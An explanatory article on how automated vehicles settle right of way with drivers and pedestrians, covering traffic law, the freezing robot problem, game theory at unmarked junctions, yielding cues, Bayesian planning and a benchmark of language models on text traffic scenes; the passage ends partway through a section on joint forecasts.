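# How self-driving vehicles negotiate right of way with drivers and pedestrians

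## Right of way, conflicts between road users and the game of chicken

An automated vehicle's software does all the driving, at least within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city in fair weather. Automated vehicles already run on public roads, where they often have to settle who goes first with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. For example, two cars may reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, a van may have to join a full lane, or a pedestrian may walk up to the kerb and stop. In each case one party has to yield by slowing, stopping or moving aside so that the other passes first. Human drivers manage this many times a day, mostly by watching how the other person moves. Right of way is the body of legal rules about who must yield to whom. These rules cover fewer situations than one might expect, and driving software has to negotiate the rest.

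*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020), a framework for studying how road users deal with one another, cites crash research in which one driver's assumption that another would yield was a key factor in fatal collisions at intersections. An overcautious automated vehicle, however, holds up traffic and frustrates the drivers behind it.

### Conflicts and interactions

Road-safety researchers traditionally defined a traffic conflict as a situation in which two road users are approaching each other and will collide if neither changes speed or direction. Markkula and colleagues observed that this leaves out most everyday negotiation, because attentive people often adjust so early that no collision course arises. They proposed a wider notion, the space-sharing conflict, or conflict for short: a situation from which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road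 users intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. An intention here is whatever a road user is set on doing next, which others can only infer.

People looking at the same street may therefore disagree about whether it contains a conflict. Suppose a pedestrian walks towards the road looking at a phone. The conflict is obvious to the driver of an approaching car, but there is none for the pedestrian, who has not noticed the car. A bystander who thinks the pedestrian has probably seen the car and means to stop would call it a potential conflict. Markkula and colleagues defend this consequence of the definition, I think rightly, on the grounds that road users can act only on the information they have.

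The same framework defines an interaction as a conflict that influences the behaviour of at least two road users. If a pedestrian waits for a car to pass and the driver continues at the same speed without glancing at the pedestrian, only the pedestrian has adapted, so the two have not interacted under this definition. They have interacted if the driver saw the pedestrian and deliberately looked away to show that the car would not stop. For designing automated vehicles, it is more useful to count any conflict in which at least one road user changes behaviour because of the other, since the software has to handle pedestrians who wait as well as those who negotiate.

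### What traffic law leaves open

Traffic signals settle some conflicts without negotiation. When one driver has a green light and the other a red, neither needs to guess who goes first. Where there is no signal, the law often sets no right of way or makes it depend on the circumstances.

In Britain, the rules in *The Official Highway Code* never give anyone right of way; they only advise when to give way. Rule 146 warns of unmarked junctions on side roads and country lanes "where nobody has priority". SmartDriving's *Unmarked crossroads*, a lesson for driving instructors, notes that drivers can often tell at a glance which is the through road from the width of the roads and the volume of traffic. But the other driver may read the same junction differently, so the lesson advises pupils never to assume priority.

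North American rules are more definite. According to the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, the first vehicle to reach an intersection without signs goes first, and a driver who arrives at the same time as someone else yields to the one on the right. The same procedure applies after stopping at a four-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign. This works well for two cars at right angles if the drivers agree that they arrived together, but if the driver on the left is convinced of having arrived half a second earlier, both can believe they have right of way. If four cars stop at the same time, one on each approach, every driver has somebody on the right, so under the rule all four must wait. Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook* gives the same rule and advises drivers to roll slowly forward after stopping to show that they intend to proceed.

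Other provisions depend on drivers' judgement. Section 21802 of the state's Vehicle Code, as printed in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), requires a driver at a stop sign to yield to vehicles close enough to be "an immediate hazard" until it is possible to proceed with "reasonable safety". Once that driver has yielded and starts to enter the intersection, approaching drivers must yield in turn. The drivers therefore have to judge for themselves when priority changes, from different positions and at different speeds.

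The law is even vaguer about merging in dense traffic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, observe that it forbids drivers from hitting anyone when they change lanes in congestion, but does not specify how they should cooperate or compete to make a gap, so social norms guide them instead. A driver cannot always wait for an easier moment. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) gives the example of an automated heavy lorry that must change lanes to reach its exit while another heavy lorry travels alongside.

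A driver may know that pedestrians have priority at a crossing but not know whether a person standing near it wants to cross or is waiting for a friend. At unmarked crossings, there may also be no clear legal priority, as Camara and Fox (2022) note in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*.

### The software chain and the freezing robot

Engineers usually build driving software as a chain of stages. Perception uses raw sensor data to work out where the vehicle is, what is near it and how those things are moving. Prediction forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning then chooses what the vehicle will do. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) divides planning into decision-making, which picks an action such as "change lanes to the left", and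 path planning, which works out the exact trajectory. Lower-level controls steer, accelerate and brake to follow that trajectory. According to *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), the planner usually computes a new trajectory at each step from the latest observations, so the vehicle does not have to follow any one trajectory to its end.

In the simplest chain, prediction finishes before planning begins, so the forecasts cannot depend on the plan. The planner therefore assumes that other road users will follow the same paths whatever the vehicle does. This assumption is true in a simulated test in *V* (2025), which presents a planning algorithm. Four objects follow fixed paths and do not react to the vehicle, and the planner knows all their future positions and speeds. At one point the vehicle stops completely to let a fast object cross, then drives on. Stopping is sensible in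 this simulation because nothing the vehicle does could slow the object down.

Crosato and colleagues call it unrealistic to treat people as moving obstacles, because people do slow down. The approach is still used partly because it requires little computation. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) list less computation and simpler training among the advantages of methods that model one vehicle and treat the others as part of its environment.

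Suppose a self-driving vehicle needs a three-second gap to merge, but the cars in the target lane are two seconds apart. If its planner forecasts that every car will hold a constant speed, it finds no usable gap now or later, so the vehicle waits at the end of its lane until the traffic thins out. A human driver would indicate and edge towards the line, and quite often the driver behind would slow down enough to open the extra second. A forecast that ignores the vehicle's own plan will miss this gap, because the other driver opens it only in response to the attempt to merge.

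In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied the extreme case, a robot trying to cross a dense crowd. The robot's software forecasts each person's path separately. Since nobody walks exactly as predicted, each forecast is a region instead of a line, and the region grows the further ahead the software predicts. The regions soon cover the whole floor, so the planner rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes a needless detour, a failure known as the freezing robot problem.

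Trautman and Krause argued that uncertainty about individuals has little to do with the problem, so more accurate forecasts would do little to solve it. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman's 2013 doctoral thesis, explains that in a dense enough crowd the robot freezes even if the planner knows each person's exact path. If several people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, the planner finds no gap, and the robot must go round them even when they would have been willing to step apart. People get through crowds by making room for one another, and separate forecasts of each person's path leave this out.

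Trautman tested robot planners over 488 runs in a university dining hall at busy times. At densities near one person per square metre, a planner that modelled how people and the robot avoid each other, and allowed for people's several possible destinations, did about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely. A planner that did not model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Assuming that people would not cooperate therefore did not make the robot safer, because evasive manoeuvres can themselves be dangerous. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to avoid people.

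Counting on others to make room is riskier for a car on the road than it is in a dining hall. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a tradeoff between relying on predictions and planning for the worst case. Accurate predictions allow efficient movement, but the constraints meant to prevent a collision can fail if others behave in ways the model does not cover. Worst-case planning does not need accurate predictions, only correct limits on what others can do, but it is known to cause freezing in dense crowds.

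### Two cars at an unmarked junction

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can describe the problem more exactly. For example, two cars, A and B, might reach an unmarked junction at the same time on crossing paths. Each driver must choose whether to go or yield before seeing what the other does. A payoff measures how good an outcome is for one driver, here in seconds gained or lost. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

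| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −100, −100 | 0, −4 |
| **A yields** | −4, 0 | −5, −5 |

If one driver goes and the other yields, the first loses no time and the second loses four seconds. If both yield, each loses five seconds, because they have slowed down and still have to decide who goes first. If both go, they crash, and the table provisionally lists the loss as 100 seconds each. Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, ranks the outcomes for two drivers at a crossroads in the same order.

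Traffic researchers commonly call this kind of situation a game of chicken, because each side prefers to go first but both going is the worst outcome. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* (Merrick and Shafi, 2013) defines chicken more narrowly, as a game in which a player would rather see both give way than give way alone. Here a player would rather give way alone, which makes the game "Leader" in that classification. The difference does not affect which equilibria exist.

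A strategy is a player's rule for choosing. The simplest strategies are "always go" and "always yield". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing their own alone. To find the equilibria, check each cell of the table in turn:

- Both go: either driver could switch to yielding and lose 4 seconds instead of 100, so this is not an equilibrium.
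- Both yield: either could switch to going and lose nothing instead of 5, so this is not one either.
- A goes and B yields: A would lose by yielding (from 0 to −5), and B would lose by going (from −4 to −100). This is an equilibrium.
- B goes and A yields: by symmetry, this is an equilibrium too.

Either equilibrium is a good way to get two cars through a junction, but each driver prefers a different one, and nothing in the table determines which one will occur.

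There is a third equilibrium, in which the drivers leave the choice to chance. A strategy of this kind, which assigns a probability to each action, is a mixed strategy. Let *p* be the probability that B goes. If A goes, A's average payoff is −100*p*. If A yields, it is −4*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 5. A has a reason to mix only if the two are equal:

−100*p* = *p* − 5, so *p* = 5/101, or about 5%.

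If B went any less often, A would do best always to go, and if B went any more often, A would do best always to yield. By the same reasoning, A's probability of going is also 5/101. Both drivers then go in (5/101)² of encounters, or about 1 in 400. Both yield in about 90%, and exactly one goes, as should happen, in a little over 9%. Each driver loses 4.95 seconds on average, which is worse than yielding to a driver who is certain to go.

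One can read the 5% as the share of drivers in a population who push on in such a situation, without supposing that any driver decides at random. Even then, it is more a benchmark than a forecast, since, as Merrick and Shafi note, people depart from Nash equilibrium in many kinds of strategic interaction. The calculation does show how drivers' incentives shift when the stakes change.

A crash is worse than a 100-second delay. If it is as bad as a delay of *C* seconds, the same equation gives *p* = 5/(*C* + 1). Suppose *C* is 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, which still understates the harm of a serious collision. Each driver then goes about once in 200,000 encounters. They crash in roughly 1 encounter in 40 billion, but both yield more than 99.99% of the time, so they make almost no progress. Making drivers more afraid of a crash doesn't change the two better equilibria,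 in which one driver goes and the other yields, and it doesn't help them reach either one.

Worst-case planning also leads to a standstill. The worst payoff is −100 for going and −5 for yielding, so a planner that guards against the worst always yields. If both cars use this planner, both stop. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) reports a similar result with pairs of small personal vehicles. When the software in each vehicle predicted that its partner would take a contested gap, both held back, and stalls rose by 0.21 per run. On clockwise courses, they rose from zero to 0.42 per run. Planning against the partner's worst possible action also reduced progress, and on anticlockwise courses it raised stalls from 0.08 to 0.42 per run.

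The drivers lack a way to settle who goes first, and almost any rule will work if both follow it. Suppose the car on the right goes first, and each driver is on the right half the time. In each encounter, one driver loses four seconds and the other loses none. Each driver therefore loses an average of two seconds, compared with nearly five in the mixed equilibrium, and nobody crashes. The rule is also self-enforcing, because a driver who expects the other to follow it can only lose by breaking it.

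Where no rule applies, the drivers have to improvise one. Merrick and Shafi give the example of a driver at a one-lane bridge flashing their headlights to let the other through. A driver can also visibly commit first and leave the other to respond, which turns the encounter into a leader-follower game. Or both can edge forward and keep reconsidering, which is a repeated form of chicken. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) modelled this in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* and found that if position is the only signal of intention, even optimal play leaves some chance of a collision.

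## Inferring whether another road user will yield

At the unmarked junction, either driver could choose easily if they knew what the other was about to do. Drivers and driving software both have to estimate this from how the other road user behaves. They use formal signals, such as indicators and flashed headlights, and implicit cues, meaning any other movement, position, posture or gaze that reveals an intention.

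Drivers and pedestrians rarely signal to each other explicitly. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, recorded 701 encounters at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich. No driver honked, fewer than 1% flashed their lights, and about 4% made a hand gesture. About 6% of pedestrians gestured. The researchers caution that people may signal more on slower roads, or when they are stuck face to face at close range. A wave from a police officer directing traffic is also binding. But in most encounters, an automated vehicle would have no gesture to rely on.

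### What a driver's movement reveals

Braking is the most direct sign that a driver means to yield, but it takes time to recognise. According to *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (Amann, Probst and colleagues, 2025), pedestrians judge an approaching car in two stages. While the car is far away, they go by the time gap, which is how long the car would take to reach them at its current speed. If the gap is too short, they wait and cross only if the car clearly slows down.

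An example shows why the second stage is harder. Suppose a car is 20 metres from a crossing and travelling at 10 metres per second, so the time gap is two seconds. If the driver brakes steadily to stop exactly at the crossing, the gap falls to 1.5 seconds after one second, 1.0 after two and 0.5 after three. If the driver holds speed, it falls to 1.0 after one second and zero after two. The gap shrinks either way, so the observer has to notice that it shrinks half as fast when the driver brakes. Two tenths of a second after braking begins, the gap is 1.9 seconds instead of 1.8, a difference few people could detect. Software has better instruments but has to detect the same small difference.

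A vehicle's speed before it starts braking also helps predict whether the driver will yield. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,314 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at 18 junctions without traffic lights in Minnesota. Vehicles that yielded averaged 10 mph, and those that did not averaged 27 mph. In a statistical model that held other factors fixed, each extra mile per hour lowered the odds of yielding by about 21%, and speed was the strongest predictor. Part of this relationship is circular, because the annotator counted drivers as yielding if they altered speed or stopped, so a low speed may be the yielding itself rather than an advance sign of it.

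*An Experimental Study of Driver and Pedestrian Interaction during the Crossing Conflict* describes an experiment in which trained pedestrians began to cross in front of ordinary drivers 960 times at two sites. The researchers measured how each vehicle's speed then changed. Drivers slowed or stopped more often if they had been approaching slowly.

A car's position in its lane can also indicate whether the driver will yield. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, describe an experiment that put a driver and a pedestrian in linked simulators. Drivers moved sideways away from the pedestrian when they were not going to yield, and towards the pedestrian when they were. This is presumably because a driver who plans to pass leaves extra room, which a driver who plans to stop has no need to do. A planner that treated movement away from a pedestrian as a sign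 of yielding would therefore mistake drivers who plan to pass for drivers who plan to stop.

On motorways, drivers attend more to position and spacing than to indicators. Lee and Domeyer also report a study in which drivers described aloud how they understood lane changes. Implicit cues such as forward and sideways movement made up 42% of what they mentioned, context such as the spacing of vehicles 45%, and explicit signals only 13%. These percentages measure what drivers noticed, not how often each cue led them to a correct prediction.

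### What a pedestrian's body reveals

Whether a pedestrian goes first depends heavily on the time gap the vehicle leaves. Amann and colleagues model this with an S-shaped curve, which they set to approximate the results of earlier studies. For a gap of τ seconds, the probability that a pedestrian accepts it is

1 / (1 + exp(−1.2(τ − 5))).

The curve gives 8% at three seconds, 50% at five and 92% at seven. But Crosato and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on distance than on time, so for the same time gap, more of them cross in front of a faster vehicle because it is further away. This bias complicates planning because a faster vehicle needs a larger share of its gap to stop.

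A pedestrian's pace is easy to measure, but it doesn't clearly show whether they will cross until late in their approach. In the European observations, an average of 80% of pedestrians slowed or stopped before crossing, yet 39% of those in Leeds and 38% in Athens never stopped. Theisen, Bergen and colleagues describe three phases in *Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed*. People approach at a steady pace, slow down to assess the traffic, and then either speed up to cross or slow further to stop. Someone who slows near the kerb may therefore be in the second phase and still be undecided.

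Theisen and colleagues looked for an earlier cue by having 36 people walk through a virtual city, using a headset and a treadmill that moves in every direction. Each person came to 40 two-lane roads. On 36 of them, a car approached from the left or the right at a constant 30, 40 or 50 km/h. In the first seconds after people noticed the car, how often they turned their heads predicted their crossing decision better than their walking speed did. Walking speed then became the better predictor, and it was perfect shortly before they stepped off the kerb, when a driver has little time left to use the information. The cars never reacted to the pedestrians, so the experiment shows how people reveal a decision about a gap, but not how they negotiate with a driver who might slow down.

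Pedestrians who start walking from a standstill move their upper body first, which gives a car a last warning. Theisen and colleagues cite a motion-tracking study in which the head and shoulders moved forward about 0.8 seconds before the ankle, the hip about 0.6 seconds before and the knee about 0.3 seconds before. A car at 50 km/h covers 11 metres in 0.8 seconds, less than it needs to stop even under very hard braking. In another study they cite, researchers used head-mounted sensors to predict, on average 3.8 seconds in advance, that someone walking along a pavement would turn to cross. The same car would cover about 53 metres in that time, but it has to estimate head direction from camera images, and the methods Theisen and colleagues review were wrong by about 20 degrees on average.

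People do not seem to rely on any single part of a pedestrian's body to predict whether the pedestrian will cross. When researchers masked parts of pedestrians in traffic videos, viewers predicted crossings about as well with either the head or the legs hidden as with the whole body visible. They made significantly more mistakes only when the whole body was hidden and they had to judge from the pedestrian's path alone.

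### Whether eye contact matters

What a pedestrian learns from a driver's gaze is a separate question from how a driver responds to a pedestrian's gaze.

*Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019) found that people overestimate how well they can see drivers. In a survey, 66% said they try to make eye contact with drivers when they cross, and 79% believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to do so. The researchers then showed them photographs of a car in nine kinds of light, at distances from 5 to 30 metres. In 91% of answers at 15 metres, and about 60% at 5 metres, participants said they could not tell where the driver was looking. After the test, the share who believed that pedestrians can see well enough to make eye contact fell to 53%.

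Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of drivers’ eye contact on pedestrians’ perceived safety*, got a more favourable result for eye contact. They showed 1,835 people animated videos of an approaching car and asked them to hold down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. Viewers held it 50% of the time when the driver made eye contact and 31% when the driver did not, although the car's motion had a stronger effect. The two studies are compatible because the car in the videos approached at only 13 km/h, the picture was zoomed in, and the driver's whole head visibly turned. Eye contact can reassure pedestrians in slow, close encounters where they can see it, but at ordinary town speeds most have to decide whether to cross before the driver's eyes are visible.

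The evidence that drivers are more likely to stop when a pedestrian stares at them is weaker than its fame suggests. In an experiment with 2,560 drivers at French crossings, about 68% stopped when a pedestrian stared at the driver's face and about 55% when the pedestrian looked over the driver's head. The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* gives the second figure as the share who did *not* stop, but its other totals make sense only if 55% stopped. Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025) reports the retraction of five other papers by the study's lead author, Nicolas Guéguen, whose university had cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019. The staring experiment is not among the five, but building its 13-point effect into a planner would be unwise unless another team can replicate it.

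Gaze is hard to use for predicting what a pedestrian will do, mainly because nearly all pedestrians look at the approaching vehicle. In the European observations, 89% did. Looking would help distinguish pedestrians who mean to cross from those who mean to wait only if one group did it more often, but both groups have equal reason to check the traffic.

### How the setting changes yielding

The same driver may yield at one location but not at another. At a zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians have priority, Lee and colleagues saw 73% of drivers slow for the pedestrian and 55% stop. At a spot elsewhere in the city where people crossed without a marked crossing, none of the 25 drivers slowed.

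The Minnesota encounters cover more kinds of setting. The table gives the share of drivers who yielded.

| Setting | Drivers who yielded |
|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 35% |
| More than two pedestrians | 51% |
| Pedestrian on foot | 46% |
| Pedestrian with a stroller or small child | 54% |
| Person riding a bicycle | 17% |
| No road markings at the crossing | 10% |
| Crossing marked with two solid white lines | 69% |
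| Speed limit of 30 mph | 44% |
| Speed limit of 35 mph | 25% |

Some of these differences may only reflect which junctions were filmed, so they may not work as rules to program into a car. Only three of the 18 junctions had the two-line marking, and two of those three supplied 45% of all the encounters. At one of them, drivers yielded 70% of the time, perhaps because it was busy with pedestrians and drivers expected them. Yang and colleagues used a statistical procedure to select the most useful predictors, which kept vehicle speed, crossing width and several facts about the neighbourhood but dropped group size, strollers and markings.

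Drivers yielded 75% of the time when an oncoming driver had yielded and 3% of the time when the oncoming driver had not. But with other factors held fixed, drivers had *lower* odds of yielding when the oncoming driver had yielded. Yang and colleagues attribute this reversal to confounding, meaning that a third factor influences both drivers' behavior. The experiment with trained pedestrians is better evidence on markings because its researchers deliberately varied the conditions. It also found that drivers yielded more often at marked crossings.

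### From cues to a belief

A planner can combine the setting and the cues in a belief, the set of probabilities it assigns to the other road user's possible intentions. For the two cars at the unmarked junction, a simple model divides drivers into yielders, who will let the other car through, and committed drivers, who will not. Before it has any evidence, car A's planner assigns a 50% probability to B's driver being a yielder.

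The planner now checks whether B is braking. Suppose a check of this kind shows braking 80% of the time for yielders and 20% of the time for committed drivers. Out of 100 such encounters, 50 involve yielders, of whom 40 brake, and 50 involve committed drivers, of whom 10 brake. Of the 50 drivers seen braking, 40 are yielders, so the belief rises to 80%. This is Bayes' rule, which is simplest to apply in the form of odds:

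new odds = old odds × (chance of this reading from a yielder ÷ chance of it from a committed driver).

Here each braking reading multiplies the odds of yielding by 80/20, or 4. Three such readings raise the odds from 1 to 4, 16 and then 64, and the estimated probability of yielding from 50% to 80%, 94% and then 98.5%. A reading without braking divides the odds by 4, so one reading of each kind leaves the probability unchanged.

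How sure does the planner need to be? Let *q* be its belief that B will yield. With the payoffs given earlier for the junction, going is worth −100(1 − *q*) seconds on average, and yielding is worth −4(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or −4 − *q*. Going is better if

−100(1 − *q*) > −4 − *q*, so *q* > 96/101, or about 95%.

The planner needs three braking readings, as two are just too few. This number depends on how bad a crash is considered to be relative to a delay. If a crash is as bad as a delay of 1,000,000 seconds, the planner needs nine braking readings in a row.

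The result also depends on how often drivers who don't intend to yield brake anyway, for bends, potholes or speed limits. If they brake half the time, each braking reading multiplies the odds of yielding by only 1.6.

| Braking readings | Belief if committed drivers brake 20% of the time | Belief if they brake 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 62% |
| 2 | 94% | 72% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 80% |

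In the second case, the belief passes 95% only at the seventh reading. A planner that used the first column's figures on a road where the second column's were correct would go after three readings, and one time in five it would pull out in front of a driver who was not going to yield.

The calculation also assumes that the readings are independent. Two camera frames a tenth of a second apart show the effect of the same press of the brake pedal, so the second adds almost no evidence. If the planner counts them separately, its estimate that the car will yield can rise from 50% to near certainty within half a second from one tap of the brakes. People seem to need time as well. Amann and colleagues model pedestrians as repeatedly judging the car and accumulating evidence that it will yield, so they can easily miss a very brief change in speed.

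The planner's initial estimate of whether a driver will yield depends on the setting. If it starts at 10%, the share of Minnesota drivers who yielded to pedestrians at unmarked crossings, three braking readings raise it to only 88%. If it starts at 69%, the share at crossings with two white lines, two readings raise it to 97%. Those drivers were facing pedestrians, not other cars, so the figures only illustrate the size of the effect. Still, they show that a wrong assumption about the street can matter as much as a missed cue.

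### What pedestrian datasets label

Engineers have to get percentages like these from recordings of real encounters. *Agreeing To Cross* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) describes one such collection for pedestrians, called Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD). It contains 346 clips, each 5 to 15 seconds long, taken from about 240 hours of video filmed through the windscreens of two cars. Boxes mark the position of each relevant pedestrian or car in every frame. Labels record what people do, such as walking, standing or looking, along with the pedestrian's age and gender, the weather and the type of crossing.

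These labels record behaviour, so the researchers have to infer intention from them. They left 56 of the 654 samples out of their analysis because they judged the intention ambiguous, for instance when the person stood far from the crossing. That is reasonable for a study of how people cross, but a vehicle on the road also has to account for people whose intentions are unclear.

The omission also makes looking appear more useful than it is. Rasouli and colleagues report that about 90% of pedestrians looked or glanced at the traffic before crossing. But in all 92 cases they analysed in which nobody crossed, the pedestrian had also paid attention to the traffic. Within this sample, looking barely distinguishes those who crossed from those who did not. The analysis excluded people who stood about without looking, and including them might have made looking more informative.

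A deeper problem is that each outcome depends partly on the driver. Suppose a woman wants to cross but stays on the kerb because the car is not slowing. She would have crossed if the driver had slowed, but the recording shows only that she stayed, so software trained on it may learn that people who stand like that do not want to cross. In the JAAD dataset, most pedestrians at crossings without signals crossed if the driver slowed or stopped, so the driver's behaviour affects nearly every label.

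The 346 clips are also limited in coverage, since 276 come from one Ukrainian city, Kremenchuk, and customs at crossings vary from place to place. In the Minnesota data, one annotator labelled every encounter, and all the encounters were in daylight. The label for not yielding also doesn't distinguish pedestrians who waited from those who crossed anyway, though the difference would matter for planning.

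Even with accurate labels, timing would remain a problem. Amann and colleagues note that neural networks trained to predict a pedestrian's intention from images are often reliable only over a period too short for the vehicle to plan ahead.

### Planning with a hidden intention

So far the planner has watched and then decided. In traffic it can also choose how long to watch and what to do in the meantime. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of:

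- the possible states, here the positions and speeds of both cars together with B's hidden intention;
- the actions open to the planner, such as go, wait or creep forward;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- the probability of each observation, such as "B is braking", in each state;
- the payoff for each action in each state.

The planner never sees the full state, so it chooses each action based on its belief, which it updates by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues use a small model of this kind in *A POMDP Treatment of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* for encounters where priority is unclear, with intention as the hidden part of the state.

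Solving a POMDP means looking ahead to what the planner might learn, so the value of information can be measured in seconds. Suppose A's planner has detected B braking twice, and its estimated probability that B will yield is 94%. Going now would lose 5.9 seconds on average and yielding now would lose 4.9, so yielding is better. If A can look once more before deciding, there is a 76% chance that the look shows braking. The probability that B will yield then rises to 98.5%, and A goes, losing 1.5 seconds on average. Otherwise the probability falls to 80% and A yields, losing 4.8 seconds on average. The average loss across both cases is 2.3 seconds, so one more look is worthwhile if it adds less than 2.6 seconds of delay. It might take half a second.

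The same framework allows for people who change their minds. If one in twenty people who are yielding stops waiting between two readings, the planner's 98.5% confidence that the other person will yield drops to about 93.5% before the next reading arrives. That is below the level at which it is worth going, so a planner cannot rely on an earlier favourable estimate when it acts later.

Sometimes a self-driving car can't learn whether another driver will yield by standing still and watching. A driver who is willing to yield may see no reason to brake for a stationary car, and will hold their speed just as a driver committed to going first would. Observing that speed multiplies the odds by 1, so a 50% belief that the driver will yield stays at 50% however long the planner waits. If the self-driving car creeps forward, a driver willing to yield will probably slow down, while a committed driver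 will probably keep going. Engineers call this active information gathering, because the planner chooses an action partly to learn from the other driver's response.

Creeping forward has risks that passive watching does not. A creeping car uses up some of the space it would need to stop, and it may block somebody else. The other driver will also take the creep as a cue to A's plans, so the probe changes what it is meant to measure. If both cars probe at once, they are back in the repeated game of chicken described earlier, and may collide.

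A self-driving car that creeps forward to test whether a driver will yield can misread the response. If a distracted driver doesn't notice the creep and holds speed, the planner will wrongly classify the driver as committed to going first and will wait, which wastes a few seconds. It is worse if a committed driver brakes briefly in surprise and then carries on, because a planner that interprets the braking as yielding will pull out. Creeping towards a pedestrian to see whether they step back is harder to defend, even when it works, because it is close to a threat.

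### Self-Driving Negotiator

Kumar (2026), in *Self-Driving Negotiator*, published in June, tested whether language models can do this kind of reasoning. The benchmark describes traffic scenes in words. Every half second of simulated time, the model reads the positions, speeds and recent movements of the road users, then replies with a manoeuvre and an acceleration. There are three scenarios:

- At a T-junction, another car will either drive through or brake to let the model's car go.
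- At a crossing, a pedestrian will either cross or lurch towards the road and stop short.
- On a slip road, a vehicle in the main lane will either make room for the merging car or not.

The simulator sets the other road user's disposition at random for each episode and never reveals it. The opening description can be the same for both dispositions even when they call for opposite actions, so no fixed action always works. A car that always stops, for example, never reaches its goal. Models are scored only on what happens in the simulator, not on their explanations.

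Kumar ran six models through 200 episodes of each scenario. The table shows the share of episodes in which the car reached its goal without a collision. It also includes results for two simple programs: one that always proceeds and a scripted expert that follows a few rules about the other party's behaviour.

| | Junction | Pedestrian | Merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
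| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Always proceed | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Scripted expert | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best average was 0.68. Three of the six models did worse overall than a program that always proceeds, and all six did worse than it on the merge. In the merge, the expert slows down once it is clear that the other vehicle is committed to going first, then merges behind it. The models tended to hesitate, yield too much, or choose the right approach but fail to complete it.

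DeepSeek V3.2's caution helped it at junctions, where it succeeded in 98% of episodes, but hurt it in pedestrian episodes, where it succeeded in only 17%. Most of its failures were stalls rather than collisions. It braked for pedestrians who were only feinting, then inched forward without clearing the crossing, and ran out of time in 65% of pedestrian episodes.

A second score measures whether the model's manoeuvres suited the other road user's hidden disposition. A model can infer this disposition correctly and still fail because it mistimes the manoeuvre. At the junction, Mistral Small chose correctly 92% of the time but completed the manoeuvre in only 58% of episodes. DeepSeek made the right choice in 47% of pedestrian episodes but succeeded in only 17%.

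Kumar first tried to make the task harder by adding random noise to the cues, but this had no effect because models that see many readings can average the noise away. Two other changes worked better. In one, both kinds of driver behave identically until the model's car is close, so early readings contain no information about which kind the driver is. In the other, a committed driver first brakes softly, as if to yield, then speeds up again when the model's car starts to go. With these false cues at the junction, Qwen3 fell from 0.90 to 0.40 and DeepSeek from 0.90 to 0.60, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed near 1.00. Gemini appears to have waited for a sign that is harder to fake, such as the other car actually stopping, which still separates the two kinds of driver when soft braking does not.

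The expert is a less reliable benchmark than the table suggests. In a separate table of simple programs, it scores 0.89 at the junction, with collisions in the other 11% of episodes. Three of the models score higher than that. The expert's rule at the junction is to creep forward and look, which may have caused the collisions.

The benchmark tests one skill and leaves out most of driving. Its scenes are text, so the models never have to detect a pedestrian or estimate a speed from camera images. Each scene pairs the model with only one other party, which follows a script. The six models were also small or already dated by late 2026, so their scores do not show what models of that time could do.

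## Predicting how road users will respond to each other

Other drivers watch the automated vehicle and may yield only because it starts to go. The planner therefore has to predict how each road user's movements depend on everyone else's, as well as infer what each driver already intends.

### Separate, joint and conditional forecasts

Suppose cars A and B keep meeting at the unmarked junction. One always goes first while the other yields, and each goes first half the time. Software that forecasts each car separately will correctly give each a 50% chance of going. But a planner that multiplies these figures to find the chance of each combination will get 25% for both cars going and 25% for both yielding, although neither ever happens.

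| Outcome | How often it happens | Separate forecasts multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B yields | 50% | 25% |
| B goes, A yields | 50% | 25% |
| Both go | 0% | 25% |
| Both yield | 0% | 25% |

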